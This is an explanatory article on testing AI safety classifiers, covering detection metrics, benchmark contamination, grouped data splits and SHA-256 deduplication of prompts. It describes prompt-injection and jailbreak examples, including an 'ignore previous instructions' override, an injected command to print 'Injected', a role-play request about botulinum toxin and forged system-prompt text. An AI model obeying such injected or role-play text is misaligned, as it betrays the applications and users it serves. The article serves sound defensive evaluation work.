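# Benchmark Contamination, Hash Deduplication and Sealed Holdouts in the Evaluation of Safety Classifiers

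## What a test of a safety classifier measures

A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt or a reply as harmful or benign. Companies that run large language models (LLMs) place one beside the main model, where it can block a request or withhold an answer. Safety classifiers are also called detectors, and vendors sell them as guardrails or guard models. Developers publish a detector's scores on benchmarks, which are collections of labelled attacks and harmless prompts, and buyers use those scores to compare products. Contamination, the presence of test prompts or copies of them in the material used to build the detector, makes the scores too high. Two safeguards against it are hash deduplication, which finds repeated texts by comparing short fingerprints, and the sealed holdout, a test set that the developers cannot see until they have finished the detector.

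*HE-Guardrail* (2026) separates guardrails that inspect the user's prompt from those that inspect the main model's output. Output guardrails can catch a harmful reply to an innocent-looking prompt, but they have to wait until the main model has finished writing. Others read the main model's internal signals, which requires access to its workings. The simplest guardrails are lists of keywords and text patterns. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, contrasts these with classifiers and statistical methods, which can capture more complex patterns. A developer can also tune a keyword list to a test, but a classifier can learn thousands of test prompts during training without anyone noticing.

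### Three detection tasks

People use "attack" for at least three things, including harmful requests and jailbreaks. A harmful request asks openly for restricted content, such as advice on obtaining firearms illegally. A jailbreak puts such a request inside a role-play or another framing so that a model trained to refuse will answer it. For example, one jailbreak prompt in the public dataset WildJailbreak asks the model to imagine two bots, one of which wants to know how to make botulinum toxin.

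Many applications join their own instructions to outside text, such as an email or a web page, and send both to an LLM. In a prompt injection, an attacker who controls the outside text plants instructions in it. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a summarising application that receives the Declaration of Independence with an added sentence telling the model to ignore its instruction and print the word "Injected". The added sentence is an attack because it overrides the application's instructions, even though it is not dangerous in itself and need not break any of the model's safety rules.

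A detector can do well at one task and badly at another. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran several detectors on about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. LlamaGuard, a guard model from Meta, flagged 97.4% of the harmful requests but only 28.9% of the jailbreaks and 27.4% of the indirect injections (those hidden in outside data). Meta's PromptGuard 2, which *AprielGuard* (2025) describes as a lightweight model for injections and jailbreaks, flagged 36.7%, 48.5% and 37.3% respectively. ProtectAI's injection detector flagged none of the harmful requests. This is hardly a defect, since its developers trained it on injections, but it would still lower the detector's average score across all the attacks.

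The task also determines what "benign" means. Jacob and colleagues call a query benign if it contains no injection, even if it is toxic or breaks the provider's rules. Flagging a plain request for bomb-making instructions is therefore an error in their test, though it would be correct in a test of harmful requests. The line between the tasks also varies from paper to paper. *JavelinGuard* (2025) gives the order to "ignore previous instructions" as an example of a jailbreak, whereas Jacob and colleagues build one of their injection attacks around it. Anyone who merges public datasets has to define the task first and then check every label against it.

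### The measures

Most detectors give each input a score, often between 0 and 1, and flag the input if its score is above a threshold. The detection rate (also called recall, or the true positive rate) is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign prompts that it flags. Raising the threshold can lower either rate but never increase it.

Jacob and colleagues show the trade-off between detection and false positives on the original PromptGuard. At the default threshold of 0.5, it flagged 22.8% of the injections in their test and 2.9% of the benign prompts. Raising the threshold to 0.99988 reduced these rates to 12.8% and 1.0%. A detection rate therefore means little without the corresponding false positive rate. In Fomin's comparison, a detector from the company Deepset flagged 99.8% of the attacks but also 82.4% of the benign prompts.

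A hypothetical detector has a test set, or holdout, of 400 attacks and 100 benign prompts. At its chosen threshold, it flags 360 of the attacks and none of the benign prompts.

| Measure | Definition | Invented detector |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | flagged attacks ÷ all attacks | 360 ÷ 400 = 90% |
| FPR | flagged benign prompts ÷ all benign prompts | 0 ÷ 100 = 0% |
| Precision | flagged attacks ÷ everything flagged | 360 ÷ 360 = 100% |
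| F1 | 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate) | 2 × 1.00 × 0.90 ÷ 1.90 = 0.947 |

The zero in the second row comes from only these 100 prompts, so the true rate could still be a few per cent.

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, so it depends on the detector and on how many attacks and benign prompts the evaluator puts in the test set. F1, which combines precision and detection rate into one number, has the same problem. Suppose the invented detector had flagged 10 of the 100 benign prompts. Its FPR would be 10%, which would make it useless for many products, but its precision would fall only to 360 ÷ 370, or 97.3%, and its F1 only from 0.947 to 0.935.

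Published results can hide the same problem. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a detection rate of 96.15% and an F1 of 97.64% for its detector, ARBITER, on WildJailbreak, which implies a precision of about 99.2%. But attacks make up 91% of the prompts in the version of WildJailbreak that Fomin used. On a test set with that mix, the same figures would correspond to an FPR of about 8%.

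The last common measure, the area under the curve (AUC), does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the FPR at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt, with ties counting as half. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5 and one that ranks every attack above every benign prompt gets 1.

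The invented detector's counts give a range for its AUC but not an exact value, because they show only which side of one threshold each prompt fell on, and AUC depends on the order of all the scores. There are 400 × 100 = 40,000 ways to pair an attack with a benign prompt. The 360 flagged attacks scored above the threshold and all the benign prompts scored at or below it, so at least 36,000 pairs are in the right order. The other 4,000 pairs involve the 40 missed attacks, which may have scored anywhere from below all of the benign prompts to above all of them. The AUC is therefore between 0.90 and 1.00.

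A high AUC can also mislead, because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. In tests by Jacob and colleagues, PromptGuard had an AUC of 0.874 and InjecGuard had 0.765. But with thresholds set for an FPR of 1%, InjecGuard caught 20.4% of the injections and PromptGuard only 12.8%. The second comparison is more relevant when choosing a detector for a service whose traffic is nearly all harmless.

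### Training, development and test data

Meta had reported that PromptGuard detected 71% of attacks in Meta's own test data at an FPR of 1%. The gap between 71% and 12.8% could have several causes, including different kinds of attack in the two tests and training data that resembled one test more than the other. Readers cannot tell which of these apply from the two numbers alone. To interpret a score, they need to know how the test items relate to the data used to build the detector.

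Developers divide their labelled data into three parts. The classifier learns its parameters from the training data. Developers use the development set, which many papers call the validation set, to decide when to stop training, which version to keep and where to set the threshold. They may consult it as often as they like. They use the test data only to estimate how well the finished classifier will perform on new inputs.

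Jacob and colleagues followed this scheme for their own detector, with one lapse. They drew 20,000 prompts for training, set aside about 1,000 of them as validation data for choosing among saved versions of the model, and tested on about 24,000 prompts from datasets not used in training. They introduced the injected instruction with 10 phrases in the training attacks and 11 others in the test attacks, so that the detector could not succeed by memorising a phrase. But they set the thresholds on the test prompts, and they write that in retrospect they should have used the validation data. This probably had little effect on the detection rate, because they were adjusting only one setting on 24,000 prompts. The FPR of near 1% on those prompts is not a finding, however, because the researchers chose the threshold to produce it.

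The procedure assumes that the test items played no part in building the detector. If so, the 400 attacks in the invented holdout represent other attacks of the same kind, and 90% is a fair estimate of the share of those the detector would catch. If the developers trained on some of the 400, the detector may have memorised them, in which case its success on those items doesn't show how well it would detect attacks it has never seen.

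Leakage is any route by which information about the test items reaches the training or tuning of the detector. Contamination is the form of leakage in which the test items, or copies of them, are in the training data. It often happens by accident, for instance when a team trains on a large public collection that already includes the benchmark. Leakage can also occur without copying. A developer who reads the missed attacks and adjusts the detector to catch them has used the test as a development set, and so has a team that tests twenty versions and publishes the best result. The amount leakage adds to a score varies, but Fomin found that AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher when training and test prompts came from the same datasets than when the training data included nothing from the dataset under test.

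### Hashes

An evaluator can use a cryptographic hash function to tell quickly whether two pieces of data are identical, both to find copies and later to prove that nobody has altered a file. The function turns data of practically any length into a short digest of fixed length. The usual choice is SHA-256, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has standardised. Its digest is 256 bits long, or 64 hexadecimal characters.

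Identical data always give the same digest. According to NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), any change to the data will very probably give a different digest, and the new digest bears no visible relation to the old one. For example, the SHA-256 digest of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3, so the digests cannot show that the two words are nearly the same. A hash depends on the exact characters, not their meaning, so deduplication by hash counts a copied prompt with one extra space as a new prompt.

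NIST's *Hash Functions*, an overview page, lists three properties that an approved hash function should have:

- Nobody can feasibly construct two different inputs that share a digest (collision resistance).
- Given one input, nobody can feasibly find a second with the same digest, so a developer cannot swap a frozen file for another that still matches the record (second-preimage resistance).
- Nobody can feasibly work back from a randomly chosen digest to an input that produces it (preimage resistance). This gives little protection to a text that is easy to guess, since anyone can hash a list of likely candidates and compare.

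NIST rates the collision resistance of SHA-256 at 128 bits, which means that finding a collision takes roughly 2^128 operations. Accidental collisions are not a concern either, since the chance that any two of a million different prompts share a digest is about 4 in 10^66.

Cryptographers keep testing these claims on weakened versions of SHA-256. The full function mixes each block of data in 64 steps. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) achieved practical collisions for a 35-step version in *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2*. A follow-up, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (2026), describes an attack on a 38-step version that would take about 2^104 operations, far too many to carry out. The full function remains unbroken. Its predecessor, SHA-1, is a worse choice for new records because NIST deprecated it in 2011 and is phasing out its remaining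 uses.

### The order of work

An evaluation that protects the assumption about the test items goes through six steps:

1. Split the data into training, development and test parts, keeping related items together.
2. Deduplicate: remove exact copies and near-copies that sit on both sides of the split.
3. Freeze the detector once training and tuning are over, with its threshold and every other setting, and record the hashes.
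4. Seal the holdout. It has to be out of the developers' reach from the day of the split, and the seal may be broken only when the freeze is on record.
5. Open the holdout once and run the frozen detector on it.
6. Report the raw counts along with the rates, including the number of benign prompts behind the FPR.

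## How leakage raises the score, and how to split the data against it

A common way to make a test set is to set aside a random fifth of the labelled prompts. This is sound if the prompts are independent. Often they are not, because people copy and edit attacks, and dataset builders generate them in bulk from templates or borrow them from older collections.

### Routes of leakage

Information about the test items can reach a detector in several ways:

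- Repeated rows: the collection contains a prompt twice, and the shuffle puts one copy in training and the other in the test.
- Edited copies: the two rows differ only by a few words, or one is a translation of the other.
- Shared templates or seeds: one jailbreak text carries many different harmful requests, or a program writes many variants of one seed prompt.
- Chunks of one document: a dataset builder cuts a long web page into passages, or inserts different injections into the same email.
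- Shared source datasets: training and test rows come from one collection and have the same formatting, or two collections took prompts from the same older one.
- Choices made after seeing test results: a developer picks a model version, a threshold or a setting by its test score.

Kapoor and Narayanan set out a general taxonomy of leakage in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022). *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023) summarises the taxonomy, listing duplicates among the failures to separate training data from test data. Samples that depend on each other, such as two from the same person, fall into a different category because they make the test set unrepresentative of the cases that matter. Removing duplicates therefore does not remove this second kind of leakage.

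Repeated rows can make up most of a dataset. Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026), in *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, examined SecretBench, a benchmark for tools that find passwords and keys left in program code. Of its 97,479 samples, 67,523 were identical to at least one other, and these contained only 6,837 distinct texts. Each repeated text appeared about ten times on average, so a random split will usually leave a copy of a repeated test item in the training data.

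Templates are harder to notice because every row is different. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) made 3,000 jailbreak prompts from only 76 templates, about 39 per template, by inserting a different harmful request each time. A random 80/20 split would put all 39 prompts from a template on the same side only about once in 6,000 tries, and a hash of each whole prompt would find no repeats. *DriftNet* (2026), which describes a detector for injections in AI agents, avoids this by keeping each task template in only one of the training, validation and test sets.

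Measured overlap also depends on what the evaluator compares. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) examined bAbI, a set of short reasoning questions that a program generated from templates. In one task, 23.2% of the test samples also occurred in training. In another, 80.2% of the test items had a match when the researchers compared only the question and the sentences needed to answer it.

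Checking for shared identifiers can also miss leakage. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) tested a model that checks formal encodings of problems, and its training and test data shared no problem identifiers. But the researchers had built the data in two passes and reused 34 problem statements under new identifiers, which affected 298 of the 950 test rows. Only 44 rows had an encoding identical to one in training.

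Preparing the data in the wrong order can also cause leakage. *REFORMS* (2023), a reporting standard for science that uses machine learning, describes papers in which researchers oversampled their data (repeated the rarer samples to balance the classes) before splitting it. A safety team would make the same mistake if it asked an LLM for ten paraphrases of every attack and then split the data at random.

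Training and test examples may also overlap in the text around a prompt. *StepGuard* (2026), a paper on a guardrail for agents, measured how similar each test example was to its nearest neighbour in training. The instructions overlapped little, but similarity rose when the comparison included the descriptions of the agent's tools. A model trained on filtered data did not do systematically worse, so this overlap probably had little effect on the results.

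### How much copies can add

Suppose the developers trained on a share *c* of the test attacks. The detector catches those at rate *m* and the rest at rate *r*, which is the clean rate that the evaluator wants to know. The observed detection rate is then

*c* × *m* + (1 − *c*) × *r* = *r* + *c*(*m* − *r*)

and the leak has added *c*(*m* − *r*) to the score.

Suppose that 100 of the 400 attacks in the invented holdout were also in the training data, and that the detector caught all 100. It flagged 360 attacks in total, so it caught 260 of the other 300, or 86.7%. With *c* at 0.25 and *m* at 1, the formula gives 0.25 × (1 − 0.867), or 3.3 percentage points, which is the difference between 86.7% and the published 90%.

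The catch rate on copies, *m*, is at most 1, so copies can add at most *c*(1 − *r*) to the observed rate. An evaluator who knows the observed rate *s* and the share *c*, but not *m*, can therefore calculate a minimum for the clean rate, (*s* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*). For an observed rate of 90%, the clean rate is at least 88.9% if a tenth of the test attacks leaked, and at least 80% if half did.

Leaked benign prompts lower the FPR in the same way. If 50 of the 100 benign prompts in the invented holdout were in the training data, its zero false positives would be evidence from only the other 50.

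Soltaniani and Ghafari measured the effect on a part of SecretBench with 23,352 samples, 59% of them exact duplicates. They tested several models under three conditions:

| Share of secrets found | Copies on both sides | Exact duplicates removed | Tested only on unique samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 86% | 71% | 56% |
| GraphCodeBERT (a neural network pre-trained on code) | 98% | 96% | 92% |

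Exact copies alone could explain the random forest's first drop only if *c* were at least 0.15 ÷ 0.29, or about 52%, which is plausible in a dataset with so many duplicates. GraphCodeBERT lost much less, partly because its clean rate was already so high that copies could raise it only a little. The comparison doesn't isolate leakage, because the researchers retrained the models on different data for each condition, and samples that resemble no others may be harder anyway.

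Even a lot of overlap between training and test data may raise the score only slightly when detection is high on problems absent from training. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, detection was 95.5% on the rows whose problem text never appeared in training and 96.1% on all rows.

A perfect score on a test with known overlap is hard to interpret. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that ProtectAI's injection detector reached an F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlaps with public data, and takes this as evidence of memorisation. The paper's own detector did almost as well where the paper declares partial leakage, but its AUC was only 0.747 on JBB-Behaviors, a set of 200 prompts that none of the detectors had seen. But the drop may come partly from the change of task, because JBB-Behaviors consists of plain harmful requests and harmless counterparts.

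### Leaving out whole datasets

Some gaps are too large for copies to explain. Fomin compared existing guard models and also trained new detectors on the same 18 datasets, in which 47% of the prompts are attacks. These detectors were probes, simple classifiers that take an LLM's internal activations as input while it processes a prompt. The main probe used logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results.

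Fomin evaluated the probes in two ways. Five-fold cross-validation shuffles the prompts into five parts, trains a probe on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until every part has been the test set. Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation trains a probe on all the datasets except one, tests it on that one, and repeats for each dataset. For LODO, Fomin merged a small dataset, Gandalf, into a larger one, Mosscap, because both contain attempts to extract the same password and use the same system prompt. That left 17 datasets, and each AUC below is calculated from their pooled scores.

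| LLM whose activations the probe reads | AUC in cross-validation | AUC under LODO | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The AUCs in the last row differ by 16.9 points, not 16.5, so one of the row's figures must be wrong, but the error is too small to affect the conclusion. On a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, the LODO AUC was 0.910. Fomin did not run the matching cross-validation on that model because of the computation it required.

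The problem did not show up on the official test sets. Six of the datasets come with a test set that the publisher had set aside, and the Llama-3.1-8B probe had an AUC of 0.997 on these. The next table compares the probe's accuracy on these test sets with its accuracy when Fomin left the whole dataset out of training.

| Dataset | Official test prompts | Accuracy on the official test | Accuracy under LODO | Gap (points) |
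|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 27,728 | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| jayavibhav (jailbreaks and injections) | 10,000 | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role-play) | 5,000 | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (company emails) | 4,000 | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| SafeGuard (context manipulation) | 2,060 | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |
| Deepset (instruction override) | 116 | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |

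The two accuracies in each row come from different prompts. Fomin capped most datasets at 10,000 prompts for LODO but used the official test portions in full, so the Mosscap row compares 27,728 prompts with 10,114 others. The difference in prompts alone is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap, but Deepset's 2.5-point gap could easily be noise because its test portion has only 116 prompts.

### Learning the source instead of the attack

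Eleven of the 17 datasets have only one label. For example, the Enron prompts are all company emails and all benign, while the Mosscap prompts all share an instruction to protect a secret password and are all attacks. A classifier that recognises these two datasets can label every prompt in them correctly without having learned what an attack is. This raises its cross-validation score, because each test part contains more prompts from the datasets it was trained on. Under LODO, the classifier is tested on a dataset it has never seen, so it can't rely on recognising the dataset.

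The sources are easy to recognise. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify the dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, against 5.6% for guessing. This classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an LLM's activations into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. With the raw activations instead, its accuracy was 89.1%.

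Fomin then looked for features in the attack detector that depended on a single dataset. For each feature, Fomin removed each dataset in turn, divided the resulting weight by the weight in the full detector, and took the lowest ratio as the feature's retention. If removing one dataset cuts a weight from 2.0 to 0.1, the retention is 0.05. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B (28%) and 22 on Gemma (44%). The count is sensitive to the cut-off, since the Llama figure would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

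Six of the 14 Llama features were clearly more active on attacks than on benign prompts, so an evaluator who looked only for that difference would have judged them sound. But deleting all 14 changed the AUC by 0.1 points, because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these particular features cause the gap.

Fomin also tried seven ways of making the detector rely less on the source:

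| Fix | Change in LODO accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Train the detector so that a second classifier cannot name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Give the attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
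| Balance attacks and benign prompts within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Set the shortcut features to zero (on Gemma) | +0.7 |

None of the fixes came close to closing the gap. In the second fix, removing 16 random directions instead changed accuracy by only 0.02 points, so the directions that identify a dataset must also carry some of the information that identifies attacks. The effect varied between datasets, with detection rising by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of injections in emails, and falling by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, whose injections are in the output of an agent's tools.

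Single-label datasets cannot fully explain the gap, because five datasets with both labels (excluding BIPIA, where 95% of the prompts are attacks) still had an average gap of 12.5 points. But a dataset with both labels can have the same flaw on a smaller scale if its builder took the attacks from one source and the benign prompts from another.

### Leakage or distribution shift

Moving from cross-validation to LODO removes copies and source-specific cues from the training data, but it also makes the detector's task harder, since the new dataset may contain kinds of attack that were absent from training. This second effect is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it has to handle. A detector that misses password extraction because it was trained on no examples of it has a real weakness, but its earlier score was not necessarily contaminated.

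Exact copies could explain little of the gap under this formula. AUC is the share of attack–benign pairs ranked correctly, so the formula applies if *c* is the share of pairs that include a copied prompt. If the clean AUC is 0.912, copies could raise it to 0.996 only if at least 0.084 ÷ 0.088, or about 95%, of all pairs included one.

Fomin's own audit supports this. It found that 10.5% of the prompts, all of them benign, had an exact duplicate in another dataset. Cross-validation permits this leakage, as Fomin says, but LODO cannot eliminate it, as Fomin also claims, because the other copy stays in training when the evaluator leaves out one dataset. For the same reason, Fomin is right that removing the duplicates would probably widen the gap. The audit does not report how many prompts or templates are repeated within each dataset, so their contribution is unknown.

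Part of the gap could also come from the way LODO computes a pooled AUC. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, showed that leaving out a sample with one label raises the other label's share of the training data. Many models then shift the sample's score towards that other label. On random data, where the AUC should be 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) also warns that pooling scores from different rounds can bias the AUC downwards.

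Datasets with a single label are prone to this problem. Leaving out Mosscap lowers the share of attacks in Fomin's training data from 47% to about 41%, and leaving out Enron raises it to about 52%. But Fomin's logistic regression gave attacks and benign prompts equal total weight, which should cancel the simplest form of the bias. The AUC also fell within single mixed datasets, where nothing is pooled, to as low as 0.655 on BIPIA. The bias may have added to the gap but is unlikely to account for most of it.

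The evidence therefore favours a mixture of source cues and real shift, with exact copies playing a small part. An evaluator could isolate leakage through related rows by training the classifier three times and testing each version on the same prompts. The first training set would include the rest of the source, the second would include it without the rows that share a template with a test prompt or nearly copy one, and the third would leave the source out. The drop from the first score to the second would measure the leakage, and the drop from the second to the third would measure the combined effect of source cues and shift. Fomin's study has no equivalent of the second run.

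LODO results also depend on which datasets the evaluator chooses. On the attack-only datasets, the Llama-3.1-8B probe caught between 42.8% of attacks (HarmBench, a list of harmful requests) and 98.9% (InjecAgent). The Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. LODO does not test an adaptive attacker, who studies the detector and changes the attack until it gets through. All the attacks in Fomin's benchmark were written without this detector in mind.

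### A splitting procedure

An evaluator can guard against most of these routes by assigning groups of related rows, instead of single rows, to the parts of the split:

1. Record where each row came from: its dataset, any older collection behind it, its seed prompt, its template, its document and its date.
2. Link any two rows that share a seed, a template or a document, and treat all the rows connected by such links as one group. If row A shares a template with row B, and B shares a seed with row C, all three stay together.
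3. Choose whole sources for the holdout, including at least one source of attacks and one of benign prompts. If a group extends from these sources into the rest of the data, remove its rows from the rest.
4. Where the rows have dates, take the holdout from the latest period, for attacks and benign prompts alike, and train only on earlier rows.
5. Divide what remains into training and development data, again by whole groups.
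6. Only then balance the classes, add paraphrases or do anything else that creates new rows.

All of this has to happen before any training run, even an exploratory one. If the invented detector's developers had kept copies together, the 100 leaked attacks and their copies would have gone to the same side of the split. The holdout would then have contained either 300 or 400 attacks, all new to the detector.

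A set of 400 attacks made from ten templates contains much less information than 400 unrelated attacks, so the evaluator should publish the number of groups next to the number of prompts. Long chains of links can also join most of a collection into one group, in which case the evaluator must keep the collection whole.

Grouping does not stop a detector from learning to recognise a prompt's source during training. The best remedy is to collect attacks and benign prompts from the same place, for example by inserting an injection into half of a set of emails. Each altered email and its original form one group, and the style of the email no longer predicts the label. Where this isn't possible, Fomin recommends training a classifier to predict the source, to check how recognisable the datasets are.

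Narendra (2026), in *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, applied a stricter form of LODO to probes that read the activations of guard models. Each round held out one attack source and one benign source. Six sources of direct attacks and four benign sources gave 24 rounds, and four sources of indirect injections gave another 16. Holding out both kinds matters because a detector trained on the benign source can use that source's style to classify its prompts correctly.

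Narendra also had to choose which layer of the guard model to read, and used scores from within the training data to do so. But he averaged these scores over all the rounds to get one fixed layer, and a source held out in one round was part of the training data in others. Every source therefore had some influence on the layer used to test it, though the effect of a single setting is probably small. Fomin was less careful and picked the layer for each LLM in the main comparison by its LODO accuracy, which would make the LODO scores slightly too high.

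On indirect injections from unseen sources, the probes in Narendra's study averaged 0.91 to 0.92 in balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the detection rate and the share of benign prompts let through. Fomin's probe was only 62.3% accurate on three sets of indirect injections, two of which Narendra also used. The studies used different models, training data and measures, so these scores don't show which probe is better, but they show how much a score on "unseen sources" depends on the set-up.

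### Choosing between rows, sources, categories and dates

A random split by row, after deduplication, is the right choice when future inputs will resemble the collected ones, as is roughly the case for a company that labels a random sample of its own traffic. The split uses the data efficiently and needs no record of where each row came from. With merged public datasets, it does not measure how well the classifier will work for a customer, whose traffic will not arrive in the format of Mosscap or Enron.

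A split by source comes closer to measuring how the detector will do on text from somewhere new, which is what a buyer needs to know. It requires one training run per source, which takes little compute for a probe but can take too much for a large model. It also assumes that the sources are separate. Narendra compared candidate sources and found that about 15% of AdvBench and about 10% of HarmBench, both lists of harmful requests, were close paraphrases of prompts in other attack sources, and he excluded both lists.

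To split by attack category, Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, and accuracy on harmful requests fell to 44.6%, from 71.1% under LODO, which leaves out one dataset at a time. When only one of the two was left out, the detector could still learn about harmful requests from the other. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, leaving out the whole category lowered accuracy by only about one point more than leaving out one dataset. A category split is a reasonable test of how a detector handles an entirely new type of attack, but it is too pessimistic for known types, because developers would normally train on those.

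Researchers have split data by date for longer in malware detection. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that published F1 scores of up to 0.99 for Android malware detection were inflated, partly because researchers had trained on samples newer than those in the test, which no real detector can do. An extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), adds that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

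Piet and colleagues found a similar decline for jailbreaks. When they trained a detector on one month of prompts from 2023 and kept it fixed, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. A random split would have hidden this decline by averaging over the months. The exact figures need some caution, because they simulated most of the attack traffic from the votes that templates received on a jailbreak-sharing website. Nearly all the benign prompts came from a separate log of chatbot conversations, so the detector may also have learned to tell the two sources apart.

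Most public datasets have no dates, so many evaluators cannot split by date. A date split can also leave the same template on both sides, since a popular jailbreak can stay in use for months. This overlap is realistic if the aim is to predict performance on next month's traffic. To find out how the detector handles new jailbreaks, the evaluator also has to drop every later prompt whose template appeared in the training period.

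## Removing exact repeats with hashes

Grouping related rows before a split works only if the evaluator knows which rows are related. Public collections often lack that information, so the evaluator also has to search the text for copies. Exact copies are the easiest to find, yet developers still miss them. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that a training dataset for the Olmo language models contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark on which the Olmo team publishes results.

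Hashes speed up the search for exact repeats. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a guardrail for Russian and English with 464,092 training rows. One of its test sets has 1,964 prompts, so checking every training row against every test prompt would take about 911 million comparisons. With hashes, a computer calculates 466,056 digests, one for each row and prompt, and looks for any that appear in both the training and test data.

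The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the unit to compare, such as a single prompt, a whole conversation, or a prompt together with the tool output that the model received.
2. Make a normalised copy of each unit, and keep the raw text as well.
3. Hash each normalised copy with SHA-256.
4. Compare the holdout's digests with those of the training and development sets.
5. Remove every matching row from the training and development sets, leave the frozen holdout alone, and log each removal.
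6. Repeat the comparison before every training run, and stop the run if any overlap remains.

The last step matters because teams add data between runs. Someone outside the development team should do the comparison, since the developers must not see the holdout.

### Choosing the unit

The hash should cover everything the label depends on. "Reply in French" is an ordinary request when a user types it and an injection when an attacker hides it in a web page. If the hash covers only that sentence, the two rows match even though their labels correctly differ.

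Hashing whole documents can miss repeated injections, because the same injection in two different emails gives two different digests. In *SoK: PIAtlas*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) merged 20 public injection datasets and compared only the attack instructions, or just their templates where they could separate the template from the specific request. This removed 423,876 of 868,374 records (48.8%), even without normalising the text. The TaskTracker family of sources shrank from 321,888 rows to 4,190. Far fewer rows would probably have matched if they had compared whole documents. For injections, an evaluator can therefore store two digests per row, one for the full input and one for the injected text.

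Which fields to hash also depends on the model's input. *CuratorKIT* (2026) describes a toolkit that prepares training data and, for ordinary fine-tuning, hashes the instruction and answer together. This would be a mistake for a detector that reads only prompts, because one prompt with two different replies would count as two items. The hash should also leave out the label, so that the evaluator can notice when two datasets label the same text differently. It should leave out row numbers, dates and dataset names too, because they can give copies of the same text different digests.

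### Normalising the text

Too little normalisation misses copies, and too much merges texts that differ in substance.

| Choice | Copies missed without it | Damage if it goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Unicode form | "é" stored as one character, or as "e" plus a separate accent | The strongest common form turns "10²" into "102" |
| Case | "Ignore" and "ignore" | Text in Base64, an encoding that uses both upper and lower case, no longer decodes correctly |
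| White space | Double spaces, or different line endings | Deleting all spaces turns "now here" into "nowhere" |
| Invisible characters | A zero-width space inside a word | An instruction written entirely in invisible characters disappears |
| Chat-template markers | One dataset stores a marker before the user's turn and another stores only the text | Deleting every marker also deletes the ones an attacker forged |
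| Field order in JSON (a common format for structured data) | The same message with "role" and "content" swapped | Sorting the messages as well changes the order of the conversation |

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, allows several encodings of the same visible text. The normalization form NFC combines a letter and its accent into one character where possible. NFKC also replaces typographic variants, such as full-width letters, with ordinary ones. Neither form converts the Cyrillic "а" to the Latin "a", so an attacker can still use look-alike letters to make a copy with a new digest.

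Handling template markers takes more care than the other choices. The safest method is to split each conversation into roles and messages using the dataset's own format, then hash the result in a fixed layout. Deleting anything that looks like a marker would damage many attacks. Damianakis and Psounis found that about a third of the 4,663 attack templates they labelled from 13 benchmarks imitate text from a more trusted source, such as the system prompt.

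Published methods for normalizing text differ. *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026) uses NFKC, lower case and single spaces. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) also strips punctuation but does not mention a Unicode form. *INFUSER* (2026) uses NFC and also strips punctuation. *MixtureVitae* (2025) goes further and removes common English words before comparing sequences of words. That would be dangerous for a safety classifier because many lists of common words include "not", so "Do not ignore the instructions" and "ignore the instructions" could become the same text.

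The same prompt can have a different digest under each recipe, so evaluators have to publish their recipe along with the hashes. They should also run the recipe on each text and then again on the output. If the second pass changes anything, the steps are in the wrong order or one of them is faulty.

Hashing with little normalisation may be enough to remove most exact copies. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) collected malicious "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that users install for an AI agent. Hashing the unaltered content reduced 8,414 malicious records to 7,562, and normalising the text removed only 23 more. Normalising could remove a very different proportion of a collection of prompts that people have pasted between websites and chat windows.

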